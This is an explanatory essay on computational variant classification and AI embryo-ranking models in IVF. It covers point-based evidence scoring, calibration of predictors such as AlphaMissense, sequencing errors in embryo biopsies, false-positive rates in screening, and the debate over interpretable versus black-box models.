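Many laboratories interpret genetic variants using a system from two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. A laboratory geneticist checks how common a variant is, because a common variant is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The geneticist also considers whether relatives with the disease carry the variant, whether laboratory experiments show that it damages the protein, whether the patient's symptoms fit the gene, and what computer models predict.

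Each piece of evidence for harm earns 1 point if it is supporting, 2 if moderate, 4 if strong and 8 if very strong. Evidence against harm earns negative points. The total determines the class, as Laner (2026) sets out in slides for a talk on the system:

| Class | Points | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | Over 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% |
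| Uncertain significance | 0 to 5 | 10% to 90% |
| Likely benign | −1 to −3 | 1% to 10% |
| Benign | −4 or less | Under 1% |

Sources differ on where likely benign ends and benign begins, but they agree on the harmful side.

Each point multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by about 2.08, and the usual starting assumption is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Six points multiply the odds by 2.08⁶, or about 81, which raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. With five points, the probability is 81% and the variant is still classified as uncertain. A single point of weak evidence can therefore determine whether a couple is told that their variant is "likely pathogenic" and has their embryos tested for it.

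Laboratories can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave experienced laboratories 30 variants with the supporting evidence and collected about 26 classifications of each. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain. But one deletion received 16 classifications of likely pathogenic and 10 of uncertain.

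### How much a prediction may count

The 2015 rules for classifying variants counted a computer prediction only as supporting evidence, worth one point. In 2022 Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, measured how well prediction scores separated known harmful variants from known harmless ones. As a result, the best scores from some tools can now count as strong evidence, worth four points.

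Four points raise the probability from 10% to about 68%, which is still in the uncertain range. A prediction therefore cannot make a missense variant likely pathogenic without at least two points of other evidence. But the new weight can reclassify a variant even when nobody has learned anything new about it. Suppose a variant has four points from family and laboratory studies and a very high score from a model. Under the 2015 limit, it has five points in total and is uncertain. If the score now counts as strong, it has eight and is likely pathogenic.

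Version 4.0 of the rules may give predictive data more weight. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, one missense variant labelled "predict data only" reached eight points, and all 25 classifications of it were "likely pathogenic". The poster on the pilot does not specify what the predictive data were, and they may have included more than a model's score. ClinGen, the consortium that runs the pilot, labels its calculator for the new rules a draft not for clinical use.

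### How the models produce a score

Most of these models use evidence from evolution. If a protein has the same amino acid at one position in humans, mice and fish, a change there has probably harmed the animals that had it. Older tools such as REVEL combine the outputs of several earlier predictors, while newer ones learn directly from large collections of protein or DNA sequences.

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is adapted from AlphaFold, the company's model for predicting a protein's shape. Its developers first trained it to predict which amino acids tend to appear at each position in related proteins. They then trained it to separate variants that are common in humans or other primates, which they labelled benign, from possible variants that nobody had observed, which they labelled pathogenic. Many of the pathogenic labels are wrong, because a harmless variant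 may not have been observed yet. But since the labels do not come from clinical laboratories, the model does not learn to copy those laboratories' past mistakes. It gives each variant a score from 0 to 1.

Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, was trained to predict the next letter in genomes from across the tree of life, much as a chatbot is trained to predict the next word. To score a variant, software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sequence with and without the change. If the altered sequence is 400 times less probable, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about −6, which suggests that natural selection usually removes such changes. This approach may work less well for diseases that begin late in life, because natural selection acts more weakly on variants that cause illness after people have had children.

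AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, predicts what a stretch of up to a million DNA letters does in a cell, such as how active its genes are and where the cell cuts and joins their RNA copies. Software runs the model on the sequence with and without a variant and compares the predictions. This makes it useful for variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes, which AlphaMissense cannot score. A predicted change in a gene's activity still has to be linked to a disease before it is evidence of harm.

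These scores are not probabilities of disease, so researchers *calibrate* a model by checking its scores against variants of known effect. If 30% of harmful variants and 1.5% of harmless ones score above a cut-off, such a score is 20 times as common among harmful variants. That is enough for strong evidence, which requires a ratio of at least 18.7 if the starting probability that a variant is harmful is 10%.

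### How well the scores hold up

For clinical use, AlphaMissense is at most a small advance over earlier tools. *Calibration of additional computational tools* (2025) compared it and two other new predictors with four that the professional recommendations already covered. The new tools provided evidence of similar strength and, at best, modestly improved the trade-off between strong evidence and false positives. For some variants, the evidence was comparable to that from laboratory experiments on the protein.

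A bigger problem is that one set of cut-offs does not suit every gene. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of missense variants in the general population that are harmful in each gene, and their estimates ranged from nearly 0% to 32%, with a median of 5%. The same score, providing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18.7, would raise the probability that a variant is harmful to about 90% in a gene where it starts at 32%, but to only about 50% in a gene where it starts at 5%.

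The researchers then set separate cut-offs for 132 genes and tested three predictors, REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense. Three of the researchers had helped to build MutPred2, but none had helped to build AlphaMissense. The gene-specific cut-offs improved results greatly for some genes. In *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited bowel cancer, REVEL's evidence pointed in the right direction for 53% of known variants with genome-wide cut-offs and for 93% with gene-specific ones. These figures probably make the new method look better than it is, because the researchers also used known variants to set the cut-offs.

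The benefit was less clear for AlphaMissense. Gene-specific cut-offs matched the expected strength of evidence better in 47 genes, equally well in 17 and worse in 34, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with gene-specific cut-offs, AlphaMissense could provide strong evidence of harm in only 54% of the genes. The 132 genes are only 3% of those linked to disease. The rest have too few known variants, so Chen and colleagues grouped similar parts of different proteins and calibrated them together.

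In the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*, the choice of cut-off can reverse what an AlphaMissense score suggests about a variant. The model's developers call a score above 0.564 likely pathogenic. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that the model worked well in this gene if scores of 0.65 or less counted as evidence of harmlessness and scores of 0.75 or more as evidence of harm. A *BRCA1* variant that scores 0.60 is therefore likely pathogenic under the general cut-off, even though the score is evidence of harmlessness under the gene-specific ones.

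Agreement with existing classifications can also make a model look better than it is, because earlier predictions helped produce many of those classifications and models that learned from the same evolutionary data can make the same errors. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, 25% of the uncertain variants that AlphaMissense classified as benign had supporting evidence of harmlessness on file, compared with 3% of those it classified as pathogenic. The study attributes this difference to the frequent use of other computer predictions as evidence.

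Test sets can also mislead when they contain a much larger share of pathogenic variants than a laboratory would see in practice. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* compared a new predictor with AlphaMissense on 3,394 pathogenic and 3,605 benign variants, but a laboratory that screens healthy people's genomes finds mostly benign ones. A false-positive rate that looks small on a balanced test set can therefore mean that most of the variants flagged in screening are false alarms.

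Ancestry affects how variants are classified because some populations are poorly sampled. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) note in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a statement for ACMG, that people from under-represented groups receive more uncertain results and fewer positive diagnoses. One reason is that a variant common in a poorly sampled population can look rare, which removes the best evidence that it is harmless. AlphaMissense could inherit part of this problem because its benign labels depend on which variants researchers have seen often. Chen and colleagues calibrated by gene and type of protein region, so their method does not correct for differences between ancestries.

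### Why an embryo is harder than a patient

When a child has seizures and a rare variant in an epilepsy gene, the seizures are some evidence that the variant causes disease, even before anyone runs a model. Doctors can also look for further signs or measure an enzyme in the blood. An embryo with the same variant has no symptoms. The laboratory can still test the parents and other relatives, which helps a great deal if the disease runs in the family but very little otherwise.

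The laboratory also starts with very little DNA. Xia, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *The first clinical validation of whole-genome screening on standard trophectoderm biopsies*, report that a biopsy contains 20 to 50 picograms. Their method, developed at the screening company Orchid, copies this DNA at least 30,000-fold before sequencing. Copying can miss one of the two versions of a gene, an error called *allelic dropout*. When an embryo has one harmful and one healthy version, losing the harmful one makes the embryo look healthy, while losing the healthy one makes it look as if it has two harmful copies.

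How often dropout happens depends on the method and the number of cells. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* found that dropout was common when researchers amplified DNA from single cells. *Unbiased mosaic variant assessment in sperm* found that analysis of amplified blastocyst DNA missed about 6% of the variants that should have been present and had a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

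Orchid's results are better, and they suggest that amplification does not necessarily produce many false calls, contrary to common belief. On a well-studied cell line, 98.1% of the variants called from amplified DNA were correct, compared with 97.8% from ordinary DNA, but amplification raised the share of variants missed from 1.1% to 2.0%. The company also compared 25 biopsies with the rest of the embryo, and 98.0% of the calls matched.

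Of the about 3.3 million variants called per biopsy, roughly 66,000 did not match. Most of these mismatches are probably in stretches of DNA that are hard to read and have no known link to disease. They matter most in the search for *de novo* mutations, which are new in the embryo and absent from both parents. A person typically has around 70 of these. A false call can look like a *de novo* mutation because the parents do not have that variant either. *Genome sequencing of human in vitro fertilisation embryos for pathogenic variation screening* describes a filter for *de novo* calls, designed to remove errors that amplification had probably introduced.

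Xia and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 99.99% for known harmful variants and chromosomal changes, but they tested far too few samples to establish that figure. Their table of embryos with earlier PGT-M results includes 16 with a harmful variant, from two families. The method found all 16, but its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 79%. Demonstrating 99.99% would take around 30,000 samples without a miss. Orchid's *Clinically validated whole genome screening for embryos* summarises a more informative comparison with children born after screening. In ten children, the embryo biopsy had detected 96.8% of the variants later found in the child, and 97.8% of the biopsy's calls were correct.

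A patient's diagnosis can change as symptoms develop or evidence accumulates, but a couple usually acts on an embryo's result within weeks or months. If the clinic discards the embryo, nobody will learn whether the result was right.

### How many flagged embryos are unaffected?

Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 embryos for serious conditions that a single harmful copy of a gene can cause. Each embryo has ten rare variants in the relevant genes, so the laboratory assesses 10,000 variants. Ten of the embryos are affected, each with one harmful variant, and the other 9,990 variants are harmless. The classifier flags 90% of harmful variants (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity).

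The classifier flags nine of the ten harmful variants. An unaffected embryo avoids a flag only if the classifier clears all ten of its variants, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The other 9.6% of the 990 unaffected embryos, about 95, receive at least one false flag. About 95 of the 104 flagged embryos (91%) are therefore unaffected, and the laboratory still misses one affected embryo.

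| Specificity for each variant | Affected embryos flagged | Unaffected embryos flagged | Share of flagged embryos that are unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 397 | 98% |
| 99% | 9 | 95 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 9 | 10 | 52% |

The share of flagged embryos that are unaffected depends heavily on how common harmful variants are. If 50 of the 1,000 embryos were affected instead of ten, about two-thirds of the flagged embryos would be unaffected at a specificity of 99%. The share can be much lower in families with a known disease. Suppose one parent carries a variant that certainly causes disease, half of the 1,000 embryos inherit it, and the laboratory looks for nothing else. A test with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 450 affected embryos and five unaffected ones, so only about 1% of the flags would be false.

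False positives also cluster in families. If a model wrongly classifies one of the mother's variants as harmful, about half of the couple's embryos will have it. A couple with five embryos would lose two or three on average and would have a 3% chance of losing all five.

Real predictors would flag even more embryos if laboratories relied on them alone. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* counted rare missense variants in disease genes among patients with rare diseases. Depending on the tool, each patient had on average 0.8 to 1 variant with strong predicted evidence of harm and three to five with moderate evidence. If embryos have similar numbers and the variants are spread at random, 55% to 63% would have at least one variant with strong evidence. Many of these variants would be harmless, and others would be in genes where one harmful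 copy does not cause disease. The study concludes that predictions are unlikely to cause wrong diagnoses under the professional rules, but this applies only to laboratories that also require the other evidence in those rules.

### What is in use and what is still research

Laboratories have used computer predictions for more than a decade as one kind of evidence when they interpret genetic variants in patients. A prediction about a parent's variant can already influence which embryos a couple excludes through PGT-M, although no model has assessed the embryos themselves.

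Whole-genome screening of embryos is also commercially available. Xia and colleagues describe a screening report that covers about 1,300 genes linked to developmental disorders, birth defects and inherited cancers. The software uses a statistical learning step to filter out variant calls that are likely to be sequencing errors, but this step does not predict whether a real variant is harmful. The tests of AlphaMissense described above used variants from patients and population databases, so they are not evidence that it can safely choose among embryos.

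Other work on embryos is still research. A press release from the National Society of Genetic Counselors, NSGC (2025), describes a study, led by an employee of the company Juniper Genomics, in which researchers sequenced 50 embryos donated by ten families. Ten embryos had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, not counting two conditions for which the parents were already having tests. This 20% is only a rough guide for other patients, because five variants accounted for all ten embryos. The conditions ranged from hearing loss to a higher risk of cancer, and some carriers of such variants never become ill. The lead author also suggested that sequencing could raise an embryo's chance of producing a live birth from 55% to 85%. The study could not test this, because the embryos had been donated to research and were not transferred.

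### Uncertain variants and changed classifications

Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of the uncertain sequence and structural variants that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign. A couple who receive an uncertain result may feel safer avoiding the embryos that carry the variant, but this figure suggests that most embryos excluded for this reason would have been excluded unnecessarily. The reclassified variants may not be typical of the rest, however.

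The statement recommends reporting an uncertain variant when it is relevant to the symptoms or family disease that prompted the test, and explicitly applies this to preimplantation testing. It generally advises against reporting uncertain variants in people without symptoms or a relevant family history. An embryo screened for 1,300 genes as a precaution is much closer to the second situation. In a survey of 828 people that informed the statement, patients and their representatives generally favoured reporting more uncertain results than clinicians and laboratory staff did. These patients and representatives came mostly through advocacy groups, so their views may not represent those of IVF patients in general.

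Mighton and colleagues make one exception, which applies before any embryo exists. If one partner has a harmful variant in a gene for a recessive disease, a laboratory may report a strongly suspected variant in the same gene in the other partner, with consent and counselling. The same applies to egg and sperm donors. If the suspicion is correct, a quarter of the embryos will be affected on average, so the couple may have good reason to consider testing.

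Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to divide uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups. This would help couples, because an uncertain variant can have anywhere from a 10% to a 90% chance of being harmful. But a variant's group can depend on the model, because a prediction worth four points instead of one can move a variant from the bottom of the uncertain range to near the top.

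Laboratories are also encouraged, though not obliged, to issue new reports when a classification changes. Mighton and colleagues give the highest priority to variants that lose a harmful or harmless label. If a couple's embryos are still frozen, such an update may make an embryo they had ruled out a reasonable choice. The update comes too late if the clinic has discarded the embryo. If a variant is reclassified as pathogenic after a birth, it is too late to choose another embryo, and the family has a diagnosis to consider.

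### Language models in genetic reports

Genetic reports are hard to read, and patients can now ask a chatbot to explain them. Clinics may also use language models to draft explanations. An HFEA staff paper lists errors about recessive inheritance as an example of a risk, but it gives no case or error rate. The warning comes from the staff who briefed the regulator's scientific advisers, not from the advisers.

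Suppose both parents carry one harmful copy of a gene for a recessive disease. On average, a quarter of their embryos inherit two harmful copies and are affected, half inherit one and are healthy carriers, and a quarter inherit none. If a chatbot wrongly tells the couple that one copy causes the disease, they may rule out three-quarters of their embryos instead of a quarter. With five embryos, the chance of having none left would rise from 0.1% (0.25⁵) to 24% (0.75⁵).

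The wider evidence on language models in fertility care is mixed. The HFEA paper summarises studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI-assisted consultations were shorter and patients were more satisfied with them. In other studies, the models gave inaccurate information about fertility treatment and inconsistent safety warnings, and had limited reliability in complex cases. Few of their recommendations were both based on evidence and consistent with guidelines. The models studied included GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

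A clinic can reduce the risk by limiting what the language model writes. Ordinary software can copy the variant's class, the pattern of inheritance and each embryo's result directly from the laboratory's record, leaving the model only to explain the terms. A geneticist or counsellor would still need to check the explanation, because a couple who are told the wrong meaning of "carrier" could discard a healthy embryo even if the reported result is correct.

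## Whether an unexplainable model may choose between embryos

iDAScore gives no reasons for its scores, so an embryologist who receives a score of 8.7 cannot check it the way a counsellor can check a chatbot's explanation of a genetic report against the laboratory's record. Some ethicists and computer scientists think clinics should use only models whose reasoning a person can follow, while others think good results are enough.

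### What an embryologist could learn about one embryo

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a day-5 blastocyst. If the model is interpretable, it might be a points system, in which software grades the embryo and a short rule turns the grades into points:

| Feature | Software's reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 4 | 3 |
| Inner cell mass | B | 2 |
| Outer layer | A | 4 |
| Total | | 9 |

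The embryologist can compare each reading with the photograph. If she sees that the software has counted debris as part of the outer layer, she can change the A to a B, which in this example lowers the total by two points to 7. A sibling embryo with 8 points now ranks first. Because the model consists only of this rule, she knows exactly what her correction did.

A heat map is an explanation added after a black-box network has scored the photograph. A second program colours the areas that influenced the score most. *A novel system based on artificial intelligence for predicting blastocyst viability* found that its maps linked well-divided areas with a high expectation of pregnancy, and uneven or fragmented areas with a low one. For the embryo above, the map might be red over the outer layer. That would not tell the embryologist whether the network responded to the number of cells there, their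 brightness or the debris, so she could not correct a mistaken reading.

Some newer methods also show which visual property affected the score. Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues present one, DISCOVER, in *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement*. It learns to separate an image into distinct visual properties. Software of this kind can redraw the blastocyst with a denser outer layer and show that the score rises from, say, 7.8 to 8.3. According to Ben-Gurion University, the researchers worked with the company AIVF to identify the features that most influenced a network's assessment of an embryo's visual quality. The explanation still comes from a second model, which may describe the first one imperfectly.

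Disclosing a model's training data and performance can help an embryologist decide whether to use the model at all. A data sheet might give the number of training embryos, the clinics they came from and the model's AUC. She might decide against the model if, for example, none of the training images came from her type of microscope. But the data sheet is the same for every embryo, so it can't explain why a particular embryo got its score.

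Real systems often combine black-box and interpretable methods. Lee, Natalwala and colleagues (2023), in *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection*, divide the task into measuring the embryo and ranking it. A "black-box" system goes straight from image to prediction. A "matte-box" system produces measurements that people can check but ranks embryos with a black box, and a "glass-box" system uses interpretable methods for both steps.

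Researchers disagree about which models are interpretable. Lee and colleagues count a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as interpretable, while Afnan and colleagues count it as uninterpretable. The second view is more useful in a clinic because a person can follow one small tree but not several hundred at once.

### Hidden confounders

Afnan and colleagues, including the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, argue that clinics should use interpretable models. They argued the same in a medical journal, in *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection* (2021). They do not exempt interpretable models from randomised trials.

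They begin with confounders, here meaning features that predict success in the training data but do not help a clinic choose between siblings. Their example is a model that only infers the mother's age from the image. It could have a high AUC but be useless to any one couple, and perhaps nobody would notice until clinics reported disappointing results.

But developers can find this fault without understanding the model. A model that tracks only age will do no better than chance when they test it within cohorts. A good randomised trial would probably expose the fault too.

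Such tests work best for confounders that someone has thought of or that noticeably harm the average result. A readable list of inputs makes it easier for developers to look for the rest, but they may not find them all. For example, if cell size varied with the mother's age, developers could not tell from the name "cell size" alone that it was a confounder.

### Clinics unlike those in the training data

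Afnan and colleagues also expect black-box models to work well only with the equipment and methods they were trained on. Lee and colleagues describe one network that improved pregnancy rates by 5 to 12% over manual ranking in a study of 11 clinics, but not at a clinic with a low-quality microscope.

Interpretable models have this problem too. Lee and colleagues list culture fluid and hormone treatment among the causes. Both can change how fast embryos develop, so they would also cause errors in a fully readable rule based on the timing of cell divisions. *Moving from subjectivity to standardization* points out that manual grading has the same weakness, because embryologists learn from the colleagues and embryos in one laboratory.

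The advantage of an interpretable model is that it is easier to repair. If a clinic's embryos all reach the four-cell stage two hours later than those in the training data, staff can see which input has shifted and test a new threshold. With a black box, they may only know that the scores have become less accurate. With either kind of model, the clinic first has to check it on its own patients.

### Whether explanations help embryologists catch errors

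Afnan and colleagues argue that if a change of camera setting makes a model misjudge an embryo's shape, an embryologist might notice at once if they can see the model's reasoning, but might not if they see only a score.

*EmbryoProfiler* (Knittel, Warchol and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name, from Harvard and a Tel Aviv hospital, that measures embryos from time-lapse images and lets embryologists correct the measurements. A normally fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, which hold the DNA from the egg and the sperm, and clinics exclude embryos with three. In one session the software marked an embryo's pronucleus count as uncertain. The analyst looked at the outlines it had drawn, saw that it had counted a vacuole (a fluid-filled bubble) as a third pronucleus, and corrected the count to two. She could not have made this correction if the software had given only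 a final score.

This shows that readable measurements can expose an error, but not how often they do. In a later study, four embryologists used the system to grade 12 embryos. Three chose the embryo with the highest score, and the fourth briefly reconsidered her choice when she saw that its score was slightly lower. All four liked the charts that explained the scores. The researchers did not count the errors the embryologists caught or include a comparison group that saw no explanations.

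Heat maps have done worse in testing. In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* (Kakulavarapu, Delbarre and colleagues, 2026), two networks identified the developmental stage of embryos in 245 images. Three embryologists, who did not know the networks' answers, rated whether each heat map highlighted biologically relevant areas.

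The ratings were a poor guide to whether a network was right. The embryologists rated all of one network's maps of five-cell embryos as good, but it had correctly identified only 43% of those embryos. They rated 70% of the other network's maps of morulae (the compact balls of cells that precede blastocysts) as poor, but it had correctly identified 95% of the embryos with those poor maps. So an embryologist who trusted a score because its map looked sensible could be more confident in a wrong answer.

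The researchers also compared the heat maps with LIME, another method of highlighting influential areas of an image. The two methods' highlighted areas overlapped by only about a quarter. Identifying an embryo's stage is easier than predicting a birth, and the study did not test whether heat maps change embryologists' decisions. But the study supports Afnan and colleagues' view that showing which areas influence a network is not enough.

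Heat maps can still serve as a warning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the maps for a model that predicts pregnancy shifted to the background of the image, a sign that its predictions were unreliable. The paper recommends using the maps as plausibility checks, not as evidence of how the model works.

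Embryologists can also overrule a correct score. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave 61 embryologists 90 sets of four embryos. In each set, one embryo had led to pregnancy. On average, the embryologists picked that embryo in 38% of sets on their own and in 50% when they also saw a model's scores, without explanations. The model alone picked it in 66%, so the embryologists would have done better by always following the scores.

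The gap may be smaller in practice. The model's reported AUC was 0.716. A model with that AUC would normally pick the right embryo from four about half the time, so these 90 sets may have suited it unusually well. The company that developed the model also ran the study. The study had no group that saw explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have helped embryologists overrule the model only when it was wrong.

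### Who answers for a bad choice

A *responsibility gap* arises when a system causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. In a negligence case, experts normally assess whether the clinician's reasoning was sound. Afnan and colleagues argue that a court could not easily judge that reasoning if the clinician had followed a black box, whereas an interpretable model leaves responsibility with the clinician.

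*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* raises a difficulty for this view. Embryologists may have a duty to follow a model that is consistently better than they are, and it would be perverse to blame them for doing so. The same would be true of an equally accurate interpretable model. The article also considers the view that a gap in responsibility may be acceptable if the results are better.

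A single failed IVF transfer rarely shows that anyone was at fault, because an embryo with a 40% chance of producing a baby fails 60% of the time. A falling success rate across many patients is better evidence of fault, and it raises questions about human decisions that a court can examine even if the model is opaque. These include whether the clinic tested the model on its own equipment, whether the company warned clinics about a known defect, and whether anyone acted when results worsened.

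Interpretable models still have a narrower advantage when a patient wants to know whether her embryo was passed over because of a mistake. If the software misread the embryo's outer layer, the stored reading could show the error, but a black-box score could not.

It is harder to say whether choosing an embryo badly wrongs the resulting child. Suppose embryo A is more likely to implant than embryo B but has a higher risk of cancer at 30. A model picks A, and the child develops the cancer. Choosing B would not have spared that child, because a different child would have been born. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. On one view, the choice cannot have harmed the child if their life is worth living. Others hold that parents and clinicians should still choose the embryo with the best chance of a good life. Neither view depends on whether the model is interpretable, and on either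 view the parents can have a complaint of their own.

### Values that the patient did not choose

A model can also favour a trait that the patient would rather leave to chance. The best-documented example is the skew towards boys in some embryo rankings. Afnan and colleagues argue that such a skew is hard to notice and correct when the model is opaque. They also warn of "machine paternalism", in which clinicians defer to the model and patients lose their part in the decision.

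But an interpretable model can also favour one sex. The grade of an embryo's outer layer is a single letter that any embryologist can explain, yet in the Chinese births it was about as strongly linked to sex as iDAScore was. Researchers had to compare grades with the babies' sex to find that link, because reading the grading rule would not have revealed it.

After someone finds a skew, an interpretable model is easier to adjust than a black box. In the points system above, a developer could reduce the points for the outer layer and recalculate every past ranking. A black box may need retraining, which can change other rankings in ways that are hard to predict. Developers would still have to test either model on embryos of known sex.

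Afnan and colleagues themselves limit the argument about patients' choices by accepting that a patient does not need to know whether a prediction rests on cell symmetry or speed of division. She needs to know the risks and benefits, and how confident the clinic is about them. This information would have to come from testing the model, whether or not the model is interpretable.

### Dependence on one supplier

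If a model works only with the equipment used to develop it, a clinic may have to buy the same incubators and culture fluid and follow the same hormone regimen. Afnan and colleagues warn that this gives the supplier power over the clinic and may raise the cost of treatment.

This is a reasonable concern, but it is more about ownership and equipment than opacity. EmbryoProfiler produces readable measurements, but its developers built and tested it on images from one type of incubator, made by Vitrolife, which also sells iDAScore. A company could patent even a readable points system, and a university could publish a black box for anyone to use. Afnan and colleagues also propose that developers publish their code and data, which would reduce this dependence more than interpretability would.

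### Do interpretable models match black boxes?

The case for interpretable models is much stronger if they are as accurate as unexplainable ones. Afnan and colleagues see no reason to expect a significant difference, but they rely mostly on research outside IVF. One network they describe compares parts of a new image with parts of typical past cases. An embryologist could then judge whether the new embryo really resembled the earlier ones.

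Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 models for predicting whether an embryo has the normal number of chromosomes. Logistic regression, an interpretable method that gives each measurement a fixed weight, performed best. This suggests that a complex method adds little once someone has measured the embryo, though the measurements may miss useful information in the original video.

Another study suggests that Gardner grades leave out information that helps predict pregnancy. Kritsotaki and colleagues describe a network trained on 19,342 blastocyst images that predicted pregnancy with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a network given only the grades. More detailed measurements might close some of this gap, since Gardner grades are coarse. Kritsotaki and colleagues also describe a study of an interpretable model that replaced the letter grades with continuous scores for the inner cell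 mass and outer layer. Across 15,228 blastocysts, higher scores were associated with higher live birth rates.

EmbryoProfiler is the closest to a modern alternative. Knittel and colleagues developed it with data on 47,336 embryos from one hospital, and it predicted live birth among transferred embryos with an AUC of 0.70. They compare this with published figures of 0.62 to 0.71 for iDAScore, but nobody ran the two models on the same embryos. The comparison may also favor EmbryoProfiler because its inputs include the mother's age, which can raise an AUC without helping to rank sibling embryos.

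EmbryoProfiler is not fully interpretable either. Its last step adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a separate method, SHAP, estimates how much each group of measurements contributed. Knittel and colleagues warn that a small change in one measurement can substantially change these estimates. Their results are therefore better evidence for readable measurements than for a model that a person can follow from start to finish.

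Overall, any loss of accuracy is probably small, but nobody has measured it in a direct comparison on sibling embryos.

### Unexplained judgements elsewhere in medicine

Critics of interpretability also accuse its supporters of a double standard. Embryologists can't fully explain their choices either, and people often invent reasons for a decision afterwards. In Kim and colleagues' study, agreement between embryologists working without AI was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The critics question why clinics that accept these judgements should demand more from software.

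One reply is that an embryologist's odd preference affects one laboratory, while a similar quirk in a popular model affects every clinic that uses it. This wider effect justifies more testing of the model than of any one embryologist, but not necessarily a ban on opaque models.

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* discusses the work of the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy should come first. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because they know it works, even though they do not know how. London calls a blanket preference for transparent models, even when they are less accurate, a "lethal prejudice".

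The comparison is good, but it supports black boxes only when they have evidence comparable to lithium's. It is also imperfect because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's output can change with a new camera or software version. The results of a black-box trial therefore go out of date sooner than those of a drug trial, and clinics need to keep checking that they still apply.

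### A black box with a positive trial

Suppose a large randomised trial finds that a black-box model raises the live birth rate from 43% to 46%. If a clinic refused to use it, about three more patients in every hundred would finish that stage of treatment without a baby. London would use the model. Afnan and colleagues would first ask whether an interpretable model does as well. They want regulators to bar black boxes if an interpretable model matches them, and otherwise to require developers to test the next-best interpretable model alongside the black box.

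If no interpretable model performs nearly as well, the benefit to patients outweighs the remaining objections. The trial has already shown that any confounders do not cancel the benefit, at least in clinics like those that took part. It does not settle whether the model favours an unwanted trait. A trial able to detect a three-point gain would need about 4,300 patients per group. With about 1,900 births in each group, it could also detect a difference of roughly 4.5 points in the share of boys, but not a modest change in the rate of a rare disease. The clinic could reasonably use the model if developers had also tested it for sex bias on sibling embryos and the clinic monitored its own results.

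If the trial shows only that the black box is no worse than an embryologist, the main gain would be a few minutes of laboratory time per patient. That is a weak reason to give up readable measurements, unless the time saved lowers the price or lets the clinic treat more people.

### An interpretable model without a trial

EmbryoProfiler is in this position, and Knittel and colleagues say it still needs prospective trials at several clinics. An embryologist can check whether it has measured an embryo correctly, but she cannot tell by looking whether it gives the right weight to a slow division or an uneven cell. It could therefore choose the wrong embryo even if its rule is easy to follow.

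Kritsotaki and colleagues describe a study in which patients at one clinic chose either an interpretable AI tool or manual grading, across 250 transfers. The implantation rate was 81% with the tool and 68% without it, but the researchers found no difference in live births, which shows why early results such as implantation are not enough. Because the patients chose their own group, even the higher implantation rate may reflect differences between the patients.

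A clinic should wait for a trial before letting an unexplainable model's score decide which embryo to transfer. Until then, it could use the model for measurement alone. The model would count cells and time their divisions, an embryologist would correct its mistakes, and the clinic would rank the embryos by its usual rule. This use needs less evidence because staff can check every measurement against the images.

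That trial could compare embryologists working alone, embryologists using the model and the model alone. Afnan and colleagues claim that the second group requires an interpretable model, because clinicians must accept or reject a black box's recommendation as a whole. The LOTUS trial suggests otherwise, since its embryologists could overrule a black-box score and sometimes did. But they could not first check whether the model had misread the embryo.

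Neither LOTUS nor the Illingworth trial showed that a black-box model leads to more births, so London's argument does not yet justify choosing a black-box model over an interpretable one of similar accuracy. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, which takes the objections to interpretability seriously, also favors the interpretable model when the two are similarly effective.

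## Records and audits that could trace a birth back to a model

Even if nobody can follow a model's reasoning, a clinic can record what the model did. A *provenance record* for one embryo decision would list the model and version, the data it used, and each sibling embryo's score and what happened to it. If someone later finds a fault in the model, the clinic can use these records to work out which patients it affected. Finding the fault takes audits, and some faults are too subtle for any single clinic to notice.

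### A fault found two years later

Suppose that in 2026 a model scores a patient's embryos A to E at 8.9, 8.6, 8.2, 7.1 and 5.8. The clinic transfers A, which becomes a child, and freezes B, C and D. It discards E because E scored below the clinic's cutoff of 6.0. In 2028 the developer discovers that uneven lighting made the model score embryos on the left side of the dish 0.5 points too low. B and E were on that side. Their correct scores were 9.1 and 6.3, so the clinic should have transferred B first and frozen E.

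Embryo A's own score was correct. If the clinic had kept only the score of the embryo it transferred, the file would contain no sign that the fault had affected this patient.
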